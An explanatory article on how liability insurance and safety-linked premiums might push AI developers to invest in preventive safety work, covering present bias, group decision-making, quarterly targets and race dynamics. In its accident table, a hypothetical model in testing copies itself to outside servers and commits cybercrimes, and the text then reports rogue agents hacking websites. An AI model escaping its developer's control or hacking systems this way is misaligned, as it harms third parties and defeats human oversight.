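# Liability insurance, safety-linked premiums and AI developers' investment in safety

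## What liability insurance is and how it could influence safety spending

Liability insurance is a contract under which an insurer pays damages that the policyholder legally owes to others. Drivers, surgeons and manufacturers carry it, and so do developers, the companies that train and release advanced general-purpose AI models. Its ordinary purpose is to spread losses among many policyholders, who each pay a little so that a bad year does not ruin any one of them. Some legal scholars and insurers think it can also change how policyholders behave, because an insurer can charge careful companies less and refuse to cover careless ones. Others dispute whether this would work on developers, mainly with regard to preventive work, meaning the testing, safeguards, monitoring, security and safety research that a company does before harm occurs.

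Suppose a developer has a new model ready for release near the end of a quarter, but its safety team wants six more weeks to test how the model behaves when it runs unattended. The test would cost $3.5 million, including the delay. Without it, there is a 4 percent chance that the model breaks into other companies' systems and does $200 million of damage. Fixing what the test finds would cut that chance to 2 percent. These figures are invented, and no real developer knows its own this precisely. On average, the test would prevent $4 million of harm (2 percent of $200 million), which is more than it costs, so it is worth doing. But the $3.5 million comes out of this quarter's results, while the accident may happen in three years or never, and the victims may be unable to make the developer pay. Managers may also give extra weight to immediate costs, which economists call present bias.

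### What a policy contains

A company is liable when the law requires it to pay for harm. Often the victim must prove negligence, meaning the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the victim only has to prove that the company caused the harm.

The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, defines the premium as the money charged for cover, "reflecting expectation of loss". The pure premium is the part that equals expected losses, before the insurer adds expenses and profit. Most policies run for a year, and the insurer can set a new price at renewal.

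Suppose the developer buys a policy with a $10 million deductible and a $50 million limit. The deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay. If the $200 million accident happens, the developer pays the first $10 million, the insurer pays the next $50 million, and the developer pays the remaining $140 million. The $50 million limit is realistic, since the reinsurer Munich Re sells up to that much cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

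An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from cover. Insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI across 49 US states by mid-2026, according to a count in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

Before selling a policy, an insurer underwrites it, which means examining the applicant, deciding whether to accept the risk, and setting the rate. Insurers also buy insurance of their own, called reinsurance. The reinsurer takes on part of the insurer's losses in exchange for a premium, which lets the insurer sell larger policies than its own capital would support. A firm can also insure itself by setting up its own insurance company, called a captive. A mutual is an insurer owned jointly by its policyholders.

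### Spreading losses and reducing them

Insurance ordinarily spreads losses without reducing them. If a hundred companies each face a 1 percent chance of a $10 million claim this year, each can pay about $100,000 into a pool that, with some capital in reserve, can cover the claims that occur. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks instead when buying insurance reduces the harm itself.

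The obstacle is moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else pays for the loss. If the insurer charged the same premium with or without the test, the test would save the developer only $3 million on average (2 percent of the $150 million it still bears). That is less than the test costs, so buying the policy would have shifted the decision toward release.

Insurance may reduce harm more than liability alone does, despite moral hazard, an outcome Trout calls a "net regulatory effect". In Trout's account, liability alone would induce the right amount of care if companies were rational and fully informed and the courts worked. In practice, distortions such as overconfidence, competition and companies' inability to pay damages change the level of care, usually for the worse. Buying insurance lowers it further through moral hazard, potentially by more the higher the policy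 limit, while insurers' efforts to prevent losses raise it. Insurance has a net regulatory effect if insurers' efforts raise care by more than moral hazard lowers it. Insurers have nothing to add if companies already take the right amount of care, so the case for insuring developers depends on first showing that they spend too little on safety.

Trout now works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, though the research came first and the company did not fund it.

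In what is called regulation by insurance, an insurer acts as a private regulator: it sets standards of care, checks whether policyholders meet them, and uses the result to set the price of cover or refuse it. The most familiar tool is a safety-linked premium, which falls when the policyholder takes verified precautions. Insurers can also make a precaution a condition of cover, inspect and coach policyholders, leave part of the loss with them through a deductible, or refuse a claim when the policyholder broke the policy's terms. Some fund safety research or lobby for stricter laws. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2012) sorts liability insurers' tools into seven categories. Refusing to insure an activity is also a form of regulation, though a blunt one. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington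 think tank CSIS, treats an uninsurable activity as effectively prohibited for many American businesses.

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that competition gives insurers a reason to promote safety. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, lower its premiums by more than the precaution costs, and win customers. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they add that once a policyholder has paid the premium, the insurer saves money on every covered loss that does not happen. Their example is Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police recover stolen cars. Because thieves cannot tell which cars have one, each device also protects other people's cars, and owners buy too few. An insurer that covers many of those cars gets more of that benefit than any one owner does, and insurers often take 20 percent off the premium for owners who install the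 device.

Proponents such as Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers can reduce risk, sometimes better than government, because they have better information and lose money when they get it wrong. Abraham and Schwarcz, whom Trout cites as dissenters, argue that insurers' precautions mostly limit a problem that insurance itself created. Ben-Shahar and Logue grant that insurers' interests sometimes diverge from society's, and Trout treats it as common ground that insurance reduces harm in some cases. The two sides still disagree about how often it does so, by how much and under what conditions.

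### Five conditions for changing the decision

For a policy to move the developer in the example toward running the test, all of the following must be true:

1. The developer is liable for the harm.
2. It buys cover for that liability.
3. The insurer can assess how safe the developer is.
4. The premium, or the conditions of cover, respond to that assessment.
5. The response reaches the people who set the budget in time to matter.

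If all five conditions hold, the insurer learns of the test, halves its estimate of the chance of an accident, and cuts the pure premium from $2 million to $1 million. The developer's expected payments on the $150 million that the policy doesn't cover fall by $3 million. The total expected savings are $4 million, more than the $3.5 million cost, and the developer can see $1 million of them in its lower premium. But if each condition held in 80 percent of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about 33 percent.

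The effect of insurance on safety spending depends on liability, because a company that does not expect to pay for harm has no reason to insure against it. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report* from California's working group on frontier AI policy, objected to the draft's suggestion that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they impose on others. They argue that requiring insurance by law does not solve the problem, because premiums stop reflecting the risk wherever gaps in the law, legal shields for companies or weak enforcement keep victims from collecting. In the example, if victims could recover only half of their $200 million, the test would save an uninsured developer $2 million on average, so skipping it would be cheaper.

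A liable developer may still go uninsured. One that owns too little to pay damages (a "judgment-proof" developer) gains little by insuring against them, so Trout thinks such companies will buy cover only if the law makes them. A very rich developer can insure itself through a captive, an insurer it owns, and then no outsider checks its work. For the largest risks, cover may be unavailable. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

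Sceptics doubt most strongly that insurers can assess how safe an AI developer is. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point to cyberattack insurers, who relied on long questionnaires that often missed how a company had actually configured its safeguards. They expect AI to be harder to assess, since few insurers employ people who can audit such systems and customers resist intrusive checks. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, answers that AI is easier to assess in one respect than a technology such as nuclear power was when it was new, because testers can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails, which is impossible with a reactor.

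Good information helps only if the insurer acts on it. Schwarcz and Wolff report that most cyber insurance premiums depended on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that spent more on security often saw no discount. Trout replies that even crude premiums rise with the scale of a company's activity and so restrain the riskiest expansion. That seems right, but in the example such a premium would discourage a very wide release without giving the developer a reason to run the test. Making the test a condition of cover would provide that reason and spare the insurer from calculating exactly what the test is worth.

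Timing is the condition most relevant to delay. Trout quotes John Downer, who studies catastrophic technologies, as saying that companies neglect rare accidents because managers hold their posts for a few years and corporate strategy has to satisfy investors every quarter. A premium can turn part of a distant loss into a cost that those managers face while they are still in the job, though Trout concedes that insurance also spreads some costs into the future. The renewal date matters too. If the developer decides on the release in March and renews its policy in December, it gets the discount nine months after the decision, perhaps in the budget of a finance department that had no say in it.

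### Who suffers the harm and how large it is

Trout sorts accidents by whether the victims are the company's customers ("product accidents") or third parties ("non-product accidents"), and by the size and frequency of the losses. The examples below are Trout's.

| | Harm to customers | Harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| **Small and frequent** | A consumer follows a model's faulty advice and suffers a minor harm | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted material |
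| **Rare, sudden and above $100 million** | A coding agent that one firm buys from another puts a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before its developer shuts it down |

The last example is less hypothetical now than when Trout wrote it, because the Hindustan Times reported that rogue agents had hacked into websites by October 2026. All four examples are accidents on the developer's part. The scheme excludes harm that a policyholder causes on purpose, because nobody can buy insurance for it.

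Customers can put some pressure on developers by paying less for a product they distrust, or by negotiating a contract that sets out who pays when it fails. Weil and Arnold would give such contracts wide latitude, except when the harm falls on third parties, who have no contract with the developer and no chance to bargain for one. Liability is the main source of pressure on developers to protect third parties, so an insurer that strengthens its effect has more to add there. On Trout's reading of the economic literature, insurers have less to add when the harm falls on customers, although customers exert less pressure when they cannot see how safe a product is.

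Frequent small losses produce a record that an insurer can use for experience rating, which sets a policyholder's premium by its own past claims. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may be able to do this for self-driving car crashes, which are hard to hide. Rare losses leave almost no record. The developer in the example avoids an accident 98 percent of the time if it runs the test and 96 percent of the time if it does not, so a clean history is very little evidence of which choice it made.

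Trout nonetheless sees the most room for insurers to reduce harm when it is rare, very large and falls on third parties, because customers do not press developers to prevent it and people are worst at taking such risks seriously. An insurer could not wait to learn from claims, so it would have to model how an accident might unfold, monitor the developer and require safeguards in advance. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would know which safeguards to require, since experts do not yet agree on what makes AI systems safer beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing.

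## Why people put off preventive work

Some people skip preventive work because they care little about the future, and some because they do not believe an accident will happen. Others sincerely intend to do it next week, then put it off for another week when the time comes. Present bias can explain this repeated delay.

### Exponential discounting

In the standard economic model, called exponential discounting, a person multiplies future costs and benefits by a constant discount factor, δ (delta), for each period of delay. If δ is 0.9 a year, a benefit of 100 counts as 90 when it is a year away and as 81 when it is two years away. These costs and benefits are effort and pleasure, not money as such.

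Someone who discounts future benefits by the same proportion each week treats an extra week of waiting the same whenever it falls. In an example from Crawford's *Now or Later?* (2014), a person who prefers 10 units of benefit now to 15 next week must also prefer 10 units in 25 weeks to 15 in 26 weeks. Such a person can be very impatient, but time alone never changes their plans. If they think a job is worth doing next week, they would also be willing to do it today on the same terms.

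Many people choose differently for today than for a later date. In an experiment that Crawford describes, 66 percent of people choosing a film for the same evening picked something lowbrow over something serious. That share fell to 37 percent when they chose for the following Tuesday and 29 percent for the Tuesday after that. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives an example with unpleasant work. Asked in February, almost anyone would rather do seven hours of it on April 1 than eight hours on April 15, but when April 1 came, most people would put it off and accept the extra hour.

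### The quasi-hyperbolic model

Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, modelled this with one extra number, β (beta), borrowing a formula that Phelps and Pollak had used in 1968 for how one generation weighs the next. If u₀ is how well off the person is now and u₁, u₂ and so on are how well off they will be in later periods, then today they act to maximise

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

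δ represents ordinary patience and multiplies the weight again for each period of delay, while β multiplies the weight of every future period once. When β is 1, the formula is exponential discounting, and when β is below 1, the person has present bias. With Laibson's illustrative values, β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, the weights for the present and the next three periods are 1, 0.594, 0.588 and 0.582, so most of the drop comes between now and the next period. Laibson called the model "quasi-hyperbolic" because it imitates a hyperbola, which also falls steeply at first and then flattens.

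People reverse their plans because the day that counts as "now" changes. Today, they multiply the costs and benefits of both tomorrow and the day after by β, so β doesn't affect their choice between those two days. When tomorrow comes, they no longer apply β to that day but still apply it to the following day.

Suppose a fix costs 6 now and cuts next period's expected loss by 10. Let δ be 1, so there is no ordinary impatience, and let β be 0.5.

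- Doing the fix today is worth 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1, so the person does not do it.
- Doing it tomorrow, as judged today, is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2, so the person plans to do it.

The person faces the same choice tomorrow and puts the work off again. If this happens in ten successive periods, the person saves 60 in costs and suffers 100 in expected losses. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) gives the general condition: the plan reverses whenever the benefit is larger than the cost but β times the benefit is smaller than the cost. In this example, the benefit is 10, the cost is 6, and β times the benefit is 5.

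### Naive and sophisticated people

O'Donoghue and Rabin call people naive if they are unaware of their own present bias and expect to keep to the plan, and sophisticated if they know they won't keep to it. In the example, the naive person never makes the fix. They would also pay nothing for an arrangement that forced them to make it, since they see no need for one.

If left free, the sophisticated person also puts off the fix. They know that tomorrow it will again look like a loss of 1, so they would pay up to 2 now for a commitment device, an arrangement that penalizes or prevents a later lapse. The limit is 2 rather than the full gain of 4 because present bias also shrinks the value of a gain that starts tomorrow.

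So self-knowledge alone does not get this fix done, but it does help with another kind of delay, which the economist George Akerlof illustrated with a package he kept failing to post. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) sets out a version in which posting takes a fixed effort and each day without the package brings a further loss. Say the effort is 6, each day's loss is 1, and β is again 0.5, so that effort today feels twice as heavy as effort later. Posting it today feels like 12, and posting it tomorrow feels like 7. The naive person therefore waits every day, and after a month has lost 30 by putting off an effort of 6.

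A sophisticated person asks when they would really post the package. The burden of waiting would reach 12 after six days, which is how burdensome posting it now feels, so they will post it within about six days. Even to someone with present bias, posting it today beats never posting it. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) calls such a task "β-worthwhile". The 6-and-10 fix is not β-worthwhile, so it will get done only if there is an outside constraint or something makes it more attractive today.

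Most people are probably somewhere between the two types. Ericson and Laibson report an experiment by Augenblick and Rabin in which participants acted as if β were about 0.8 but predicted their own behaviour as if it were close to 1. In a study by Fedyk, people predicted other people's delays much more accurately than their own. An outsider may therefore be better than the person who planned the work at predicting whether it will happen.

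Higher stakes do not reliably reduce delay. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's 2000 model, a more important goal can lead a partly naive person to choose a more ambitious task, which takes more effort up front and is easier to postpone. Someone who would have put their savings into the only pension fund on offer may invest nothing for years if there are twenty funds to compare. A company could likewise skip a quick security check because it plans an overhaul that it keeps postponing. The result requires a choice of tasks, present bias and some naivety, and even then greater importance sometimes reduces delay.

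### How strong present bias is

A β of 0.5 keeps the arithmetic easy, but it is lower than most estimates. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, by Cheung, Tymula and Wang, combined 86 studies and corrected for the tendency to publish striking results. It estimates β at 0.938 for money (95 percent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). Present bias is weakest for money, stronger for effort and strongest for consumption.

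Individual studies vary a lot more. Among those that Ericson and Laibson review, one experiment found a β of 0.97 for money and 0.89 for effort. An experiment with squirts of juice for thirsty volunteers found 0.52, and a model of household saving and borrowing gave 0.5. A study of job seekers found 0.4 to 0.5 for people on low and moderate wages and 0.9 for people on high wages.

At average values of β, present bias does not explain why someone would refuse outright a precaution that repays its cost five times over. Someone with a β of 0.75 skips a precaution only if its benefit exceeds its cost by less than a third, and someone with a β of 0.938 only if the margin is under 7 percent. The fix in the example gets done if β is above 0.6, and at 0.75 it is worth 1.5 today.

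A much smaller bias is enough to cause repeated postponement. With β at 0.9, a naive person still puts off posting the package as long as the harm from a day's delay is less than about a ninth of the effort. O'Donoghue and Rabin proved in 1999 that even a very small present bias can severely harm naive people when the effort is immediate, because each short delay seems to do little harm and they do not foresee the next one. This seems the more worrying result for preventive work, since one more week without a safeguard usually does seem to add little risk.

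β is hard to measure, and choices between payments are a poor way to do it. People who can borrow and save should take whichever payment is worth more at the going interest rate, however impatient they are, because they can spend the money when they like. In one study, only about half of the participants who chose a smaller payment now over a larger one two weeks later cashed their cheque within two weeks. People may also prefer money now because they doubt that the experimenter will pay later. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) examined 220 estimates from 28 articles that used one common method. People were present-biased on average, but the estimates differed substantially between studies, and researchers had modestly over-reported the bias.

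Experiments with effort avoid some of these problems but have others. A participant who works hard in the laboratory can rest afterwards. Participants may also have fixed plans for today but not for next week, which makes extra work today more of a burden for reasons unrelated to β. Forgetting can also be mistaken for present bias. Of every 100 employees in one survey, 68 said they saved too little and 24 planned to save more within two months, but only 3 did so over the next four months. Either present bias or forgetting could explain why so few followed through.

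Even a clear reversal of plans does not prove that β is below 1. Ericson and Laibson point out that people may also change their plans because they find it unpleasant to resist an immediate temptation, or because they have only a vague idea of the future. They prefer the broader term "present-focused preferences" for all this behaviour. The distinction matters in practice because someone who merely has a vague idea of the future has no reason to pay for a commitment that restricts their later choices.

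### Other reasons for too little prevention

Ordinary impatience can produce the same inaction. If β is 1 and δ is 0.5, the fix is again worth −1 today, but doing it tomorrow is worth 0.5 × (−6) + 0.25 × 10 = −0.5. The impatient person therefore does not plan to do it tomorrow either, and is following their own preferences consistently.

Other people misjudge the risk. Trout draws on research by Howard Kunreuther and co-authors on how people prepare for disasters. People tend to underinsure against rare, severe losses by the standards of economic theory, and Trout infers that they also take too little care. That inference is plausible, although buying insurance and taking precautions are different decisions.

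People put off preventive work partly because they sort small chances into coarse classes, such as "it certainly won't happen" and "it may happen", and treat any chance in the lowest class as zero. They can also make the opposite error and give far too much weight to a tiny chance once they notice it. Worriers notice smaller chances than other people do.

Optimists may know the average risk and still believe that their own is lower, often because they overrate their own skill. People also judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. They therefore overestimate the chance of a disaster like a vivid recent one and underestimate the chance of one that nobody has yet seen. Trout reports that researchers have found such biases in company managers too, though older firms in industries that have been through catastrophes tend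 to handle rare risks better.

To see how these causes differ, suppose the 10 in the example represents a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000, which the fix removes. Each row of the table changes one thing, and β and δ stay at 1 unless the row changes them.

| Cause | Value of the fix today | Value today of a plan to do it tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias (β = 0.5) | −1 | 2 |
| Ordinary impatience (δ = 0.5) | −1 | −0.5 |
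| Treating a 1 percent chance as zero | −6 | −6 |
| Optimism (believing one's own risk is half the average) | −1 | −1 |

Only people with present bias plan to make the fix, so only they could want a commitment device. Optimists and people who round the risk to zero need better information, or someone else to price the risk for them. Impatient people need a benefit that arrives sooner.

In practice the causes combine. Someone with a β of 0.7 and accurate beliefs would do the fix, because they value the benefit at 7 and the cost is 6. So would someone with no present bias who underestimates the benefit as 8. A person with both biases values the benefit at 5.6 and does not act. Moderate present bias can therefore matter a good deal among people who are already too optimistic.

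### When waiting is rational

Sometimes it is better to do preventive work later. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) describe a person who must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper would be worth 12 if written on Friday evening and 18 if written on Saturday or Sunday, when there is more time. Writing it means missing that day's sports broadcast, which is worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. A person without present bias waits until Saturday, for a net gain of 10 instead of Friday's 9.

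With β at 0.5, a naive person also waits on Friday but then puts the paper off again until Sunday, for a gain of only 5. A sophisticated person foresees this second delay and writes the paper on Friday, which is too early. So the timing of the work does not prove whether a person is present-biased.

The same reasoning applies when better methods are on the way. Suppose a permanent fix costs 6 today but will cost 1 next period, when a better tool is due. Waiting saves 5, so it is worthwhile if the expected loss from a period without the fix is 3, but not if it is 10. If the tool has only an even chance of arriving on time, waiting saves 2.5 on average, which is less than even the smaller expected loss, so the fix should go ahead today. A developer can also hold back the risky release until the better tool exists. Waiting then exposes nobody to the danger, though it has a commercial cost.

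Someone with good reasons to wait can look much like someone who is procrastinating. Crawford's account of time-consistent planning suggests a way to tell them apart. New information can change what a time-consistent person does, but not how they rank plans that already say what to do in each event. Such a person could say in March, "If the new tool is not ready by June, we will run the old test," and would run it if June came without the tool. If someone who made that plan postpones again in June, though the tool is not ready and nothing else has changed, present bias is one explanation. Another, which Ericson and Laibson also raise, is that they keep wrongly believing the job will be easier tomorrow.

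## Why companies put off preventive work

A company's managers can be present-biased, even though the company itself has no feelings about the present or the future. A company can also abandon its own plans when none of its managers would. Jackson and Yariv (2011) showed in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that people who each discount the future consistently, but at different rates, will usually choose inconsistently as a group. One of their examples is a company's board, whose members differ in age and in what they have invested.

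### How consistent managers make an inconsistent company

The fix from the previous section costs 6 now and cuts next period's expected loss by 10. Two managers decide together whether to make it by adding up its value to each of them. One expects to leave soon and has a discount factor of 0.2 per period, and the other has a discount factor of 0.9. Neither has present bias.

| | Doing the fix today | Doing it next period, as judged today |
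|---|---|---|
| Impatient manager (0.2) | 0.2 × 10 − 6 = −4 | 0.2 × (−4) = −0.8 |
| Patient manager (0.9) | 0.9 × 10 − 6 = 3 | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 |
| Total | −1 | 1.9 |

Deciding alone, the impatient manager would never make the fix and the patient one would make it at once. Together they reject it today and plan to make it next period, when they will face the same costs and benefits again. The impatient manager objects strongly to paying today but hardly cares about a cost next period, so the patient manager's preference decides their plans for later.

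The effect is weaker when people disagree less. In Jackson and Yariv's example, two people with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 together prefer 10 today to 15 tomorrow, by a combined value of 20 to 19.5. If both rewards come a day later, they prefer the 15, by 13.35 to 13. Over those two days the pair acts like one person with a β of about 0.95, while the two managers in the table act like someone with a β of about 0.71.

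Jackson and Yariv proved that if a group's members discount the future differently, any method of combining their preferences that respects unanimous wishes must be inconsistent over time, unless one member decides everything. Adding up preferences, as the two managers do, always makes the group present-biased. In their experiment, volunteers chose payments for other people who had different discount factors. Three quarters made present-biased choices, and fewer than 2 percent were consistent.

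Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that this assumes each member has the same influence at every date. A group can keep to its plans if its impatient members lose influence over time at the same rate as they discount the future. In the example, the managers' votes would count for 0.2 and 0.9 next period, for a total of 0.2 × (−4) + 0.9 × 3 = 1.9, and the fix would go ahead as planned.

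Two partners who stay together for decades might honour a bargain like that, but a company that keeps replacing its managers seems less likely to, because each new manager arrives with full influence and no stake in the earlier bargain. Millner and Heal find constant influence more plausible when one group of decision-makers succeeds another. A company that a single founder controls avoids this problem, but it takes on the founder's own impatience or present bias.

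### Short tenure and quarterly targets

Short tenure can lead a manager to give less weight to the company's future savings. Downer lists it in Trout as one of the reasons for the neglect of rare accidents. The test from the first section costs $3.5 million and prevents $4 million of expected harm. Suppose the company would have to pay for all of that harm, and the accident is equally likely to happen in any of the next ten years. A manager who will stay for three years then sees only $1.2 million of the benefit but all of the cost, so skipping the test is the better choice for that manager, even without present bias.

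Quarterly earnings targets shorten companies' planning horizons further. In late 2003, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal asked 401 senior financial executives what their companies might do if, near the end of a quarter, they looked likely to miss their earnings target (*Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, 2006). Eighty percent said their company would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance. Just over 55 percent said it would delay a new project even if that meant a small sacrifice in value.

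The executives also considered a hypothetical project that would return 16 percent, against a 12 percent cost of capital, but would lower this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. They put the chance of going ahead at about 80 percent if the company would still meet analysts' forecasts, 59 percent if the project would make it miss them, and about 52 percent if the company would miss by a wide margin anyway. So they were not only worried that the project would cause a miss.

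More than three quarters of the executives agreed that managers want to hit targets partly to protect their reputation and job prospects. One said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Another pointed out that auditors can question a company's accounting but cannot easily challenge an ordinary business decision. Postponing a safety test is usually an ordinary business decision, so auditors cannot easily challenge that either.

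Only about 10 percent of the executives Graham and colleagues approached replied, and their answers record what they believed, which may differ from what they would do. Investors may not want such cuts. *Do Capital Markets Punish Managerial Myopia?* finds that stock markets punish companies for short-sighted cuts to research, and that managers may make these cuts because their pay depends on earnings. If so, a board could reduce the pressure by changing how it pays its managers, without help from an insurer.

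### What happens to safety when earnings are tight

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, matched injury records from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, with the finances of each workplace's parent company. The data covered 868 firms and more than 35,000 yearly workplace records from 2002 to 2011, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. Caskey and Ozel left out financial firms, where few people get hurt, and regulated firms, which already have outside oversight.

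Caskey and Ozel focused on companies that had exactly met analysts' earnings forecasts or beaten them by no more than two cents a share. Earlier research had found that such companies were more likely to have managed their earnings to get there. The median injury rate at their workplaces was 4.24 per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 at the other companies. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel put the difference at roughly 12 percent.

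The comparison group included companies that missed their forecasts as well as companies that beat them comfortably, so general financial weakness does not easily explain the result. Among companies that barely met their forecasts, injury rates were higher where each employee produced more and where discretionary spending was unusually low. Companies do not report safety spending separately, so the link to safety budgets is an inference. The study was also observational, so something else about these companies could have raised their injury rates.

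US employers buy workers' compensation insurance, which pays for injuries at work. The premium depends on the state's base rate and the workplace's own safety record. Among companies that barely met their forecasts, injury rates were 4.8 percent lower in states with high base rates than in states with low rates. They were also lower where unions were strong and where companies relied on government contracts, which can be hard to win with a poor safety record. High-premium states may differ in other ways, but the pattern is what one would expect if a visible insurance cost offsets some of the pressure to meet a forecast. The pattern may not hold for an AI developer's rare accidents, which produce too few claims to change a premium.

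### Prevention that earns no credit

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) takes its title from a remark by an engineer at a car company. Repenning and Sterman had spent a decade on more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, to find out why companies abandon improvements that work.

In Repenning and Sterman's account, staff divide their time between producing things and improving how they produce them. A team that has fallen behind can raise its output at once by skipping maintenance, training or documentation. The damage comes later, after what they call a grace period. By then the team is further behind and has even less time for maintenance, so it skips more. They call this the capability trap. A company that tries to escape gets worse results at first, because time spent on improvement reduces output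 before raising it.

Managers tend to learn the wrong lesson from putting pressure on staff. Suppose a manager needs six more hours of productive work from each person every week and pressures the team to provide them. People find two hours by cutting breaks and take the other four from improvement work. The manager sees only that output has risen by six hours' worth, concludes that pressure increased effort three times as much as it did, and uses more pressure next time. Staff who fear blame hide their shortcuts. The people who rescue late projects get promoted, and then favour others like themselves.

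All of this can happen without anyone being present-biased, although managers who don't foresee the problems a shortcut will cause behave much as naive present-biased people do. Repenning and Sterman studied factories and product development, where neglect eventually causes breakdowns and defects that managers could in principle learn from. Managers have much less chance to learn from rare accidents. A developer that skips a test will usually avoid an accident anyway, and the people who wanted to release on time will then appear to have been right.

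### Causes that are not bias

A patient and well-informed company may still spend too little on prevention, partly because the harm falls on outsiders. If a developer will never have to compensate them, skipping a test saves it money at any discount rate. A company that would go bankrupt before paying in full has a similar incentive, because it would bear only part of the cost.

Companies also put off preventive work because rivals can copy the results of safety research. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, points out that tools for detecting and constraining dangerous AI behaviour may be hard to profit from because they may be easy to copy once released. Suppose a research project costs $10 million and would reduce expected losses by $4 million at each of five developers. The project is worth $20 million to the five together but only $4 million to any one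 of them, so none funds it alone.

A developer that moves staff and computing power from building more capable models to safety work also risks losing market share to rivals that don't. Friedman describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company cuts corners even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, as saying he held back on AI and humanoid robots before concluding that "it's happening whether I do it or not."

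Trout sees signs of the race in investors' valuations of developers in early 2025, when OpenAI was valued at about 75 times its last annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times. Trout still expects the race to encourage work on frequent, visible failures, because fixing them wins customers, but thinks developers will neglect rare catastrophes.

In an invented example, two developers can each test a model or skip the test. If both test, each earns 10, and if both skip, each earns 8. If only one skips, it earns 13 and the other earns 5. Each developer earns 3 more by skipping, whatever its rival does, so both skip and earn less than if both had tested. Changing this outcome would take an incentive worth more than 3 to each developer that tests.

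A charge of 4 for skipping testing would make both developers test, and each would then earn 10 instead of 8. With a charge of 2, both would still skip testing and would simply lose the money. If only one developer faced the charge of 4, it would test and earn 5, while its rival would skip testing and take the market.

The causes of delay therefore differ in how they respond to a higher present cost, such as a larger premium for a developer that skips preventive work:

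| Cause | Would a higher present cost fix it? |
|---|---|
| Present-biased managers, or managers who discount differently | Yes, and a small cost may be enough. If both managers in the first table feel a charge of 0.6 for skipping the fix, they do it today. |
| Short tenure | Yes, if it falls while the manager is still in the job and is large enough. In the example of the manager who stays three years, it would have to exceed $2.3 million. |
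| Quarterly targets | Only if it counts against the same quarter's earnings as the work would. |
| Prevention that earns no credit | In part. A lower bill gives the safety team a saving to point to, but an overworked team may still hide its shortcuts. |
| Harm to outsiders | Only if the cost reflects their losses. Bringing a bill forward does nothing if the company was never going to receive it. |
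| Research that rivals can copy | Mostly not. A charge based on one developer's own risk leaves out the benefit to the others. Shared funding would be a more direct remedy. |
| The race for market share | Only if it exceeds the value of getting ahead and rivals face it too. |

The problems in the last two rows are the hardest to address for an insurer that covers one developer at a time. The $1 million discount in the first section's example is more than enough to change a close decision about a test, but it is tiny compared with the value of a lead in a market that investors expect to be enormous.

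### What AI developers have done

The evidence that developers rush their testing comes largely from the press. Trout cites a growing number of news stories about leading companies that rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing the model, although these tests are supposed to warn of catastrophic risks before release. In a July 2024 Washington Post story, OpenAI employees complained that the company had failed the first test of its promise to make its AI safe. Trout also notes that OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" team, its only team dedicated to keeping future superhuman systems safe and under control.

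Journalists rarely report on a test that ran on schedule, so these stories cannot show how common the problem is. They also fit several explanations. A company might rush a test because its managers are present-biased, because a rival is about to release a model, or because it doesn't expect to pay for any harm. Telling these apart requires knowing what the company had planned and what changed afterward.

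Trout also cites a survey in which about 70 percent of machine learning experts said safety research should get more priority or much more. Fewer chose "much more" when the question's examples included frequent, smaller harms such as biased decisions. Trout infers that work on catastrophic risks is especially neglected. The survey is weaker evidence than the news stories because it records what experts want, not what developers do.

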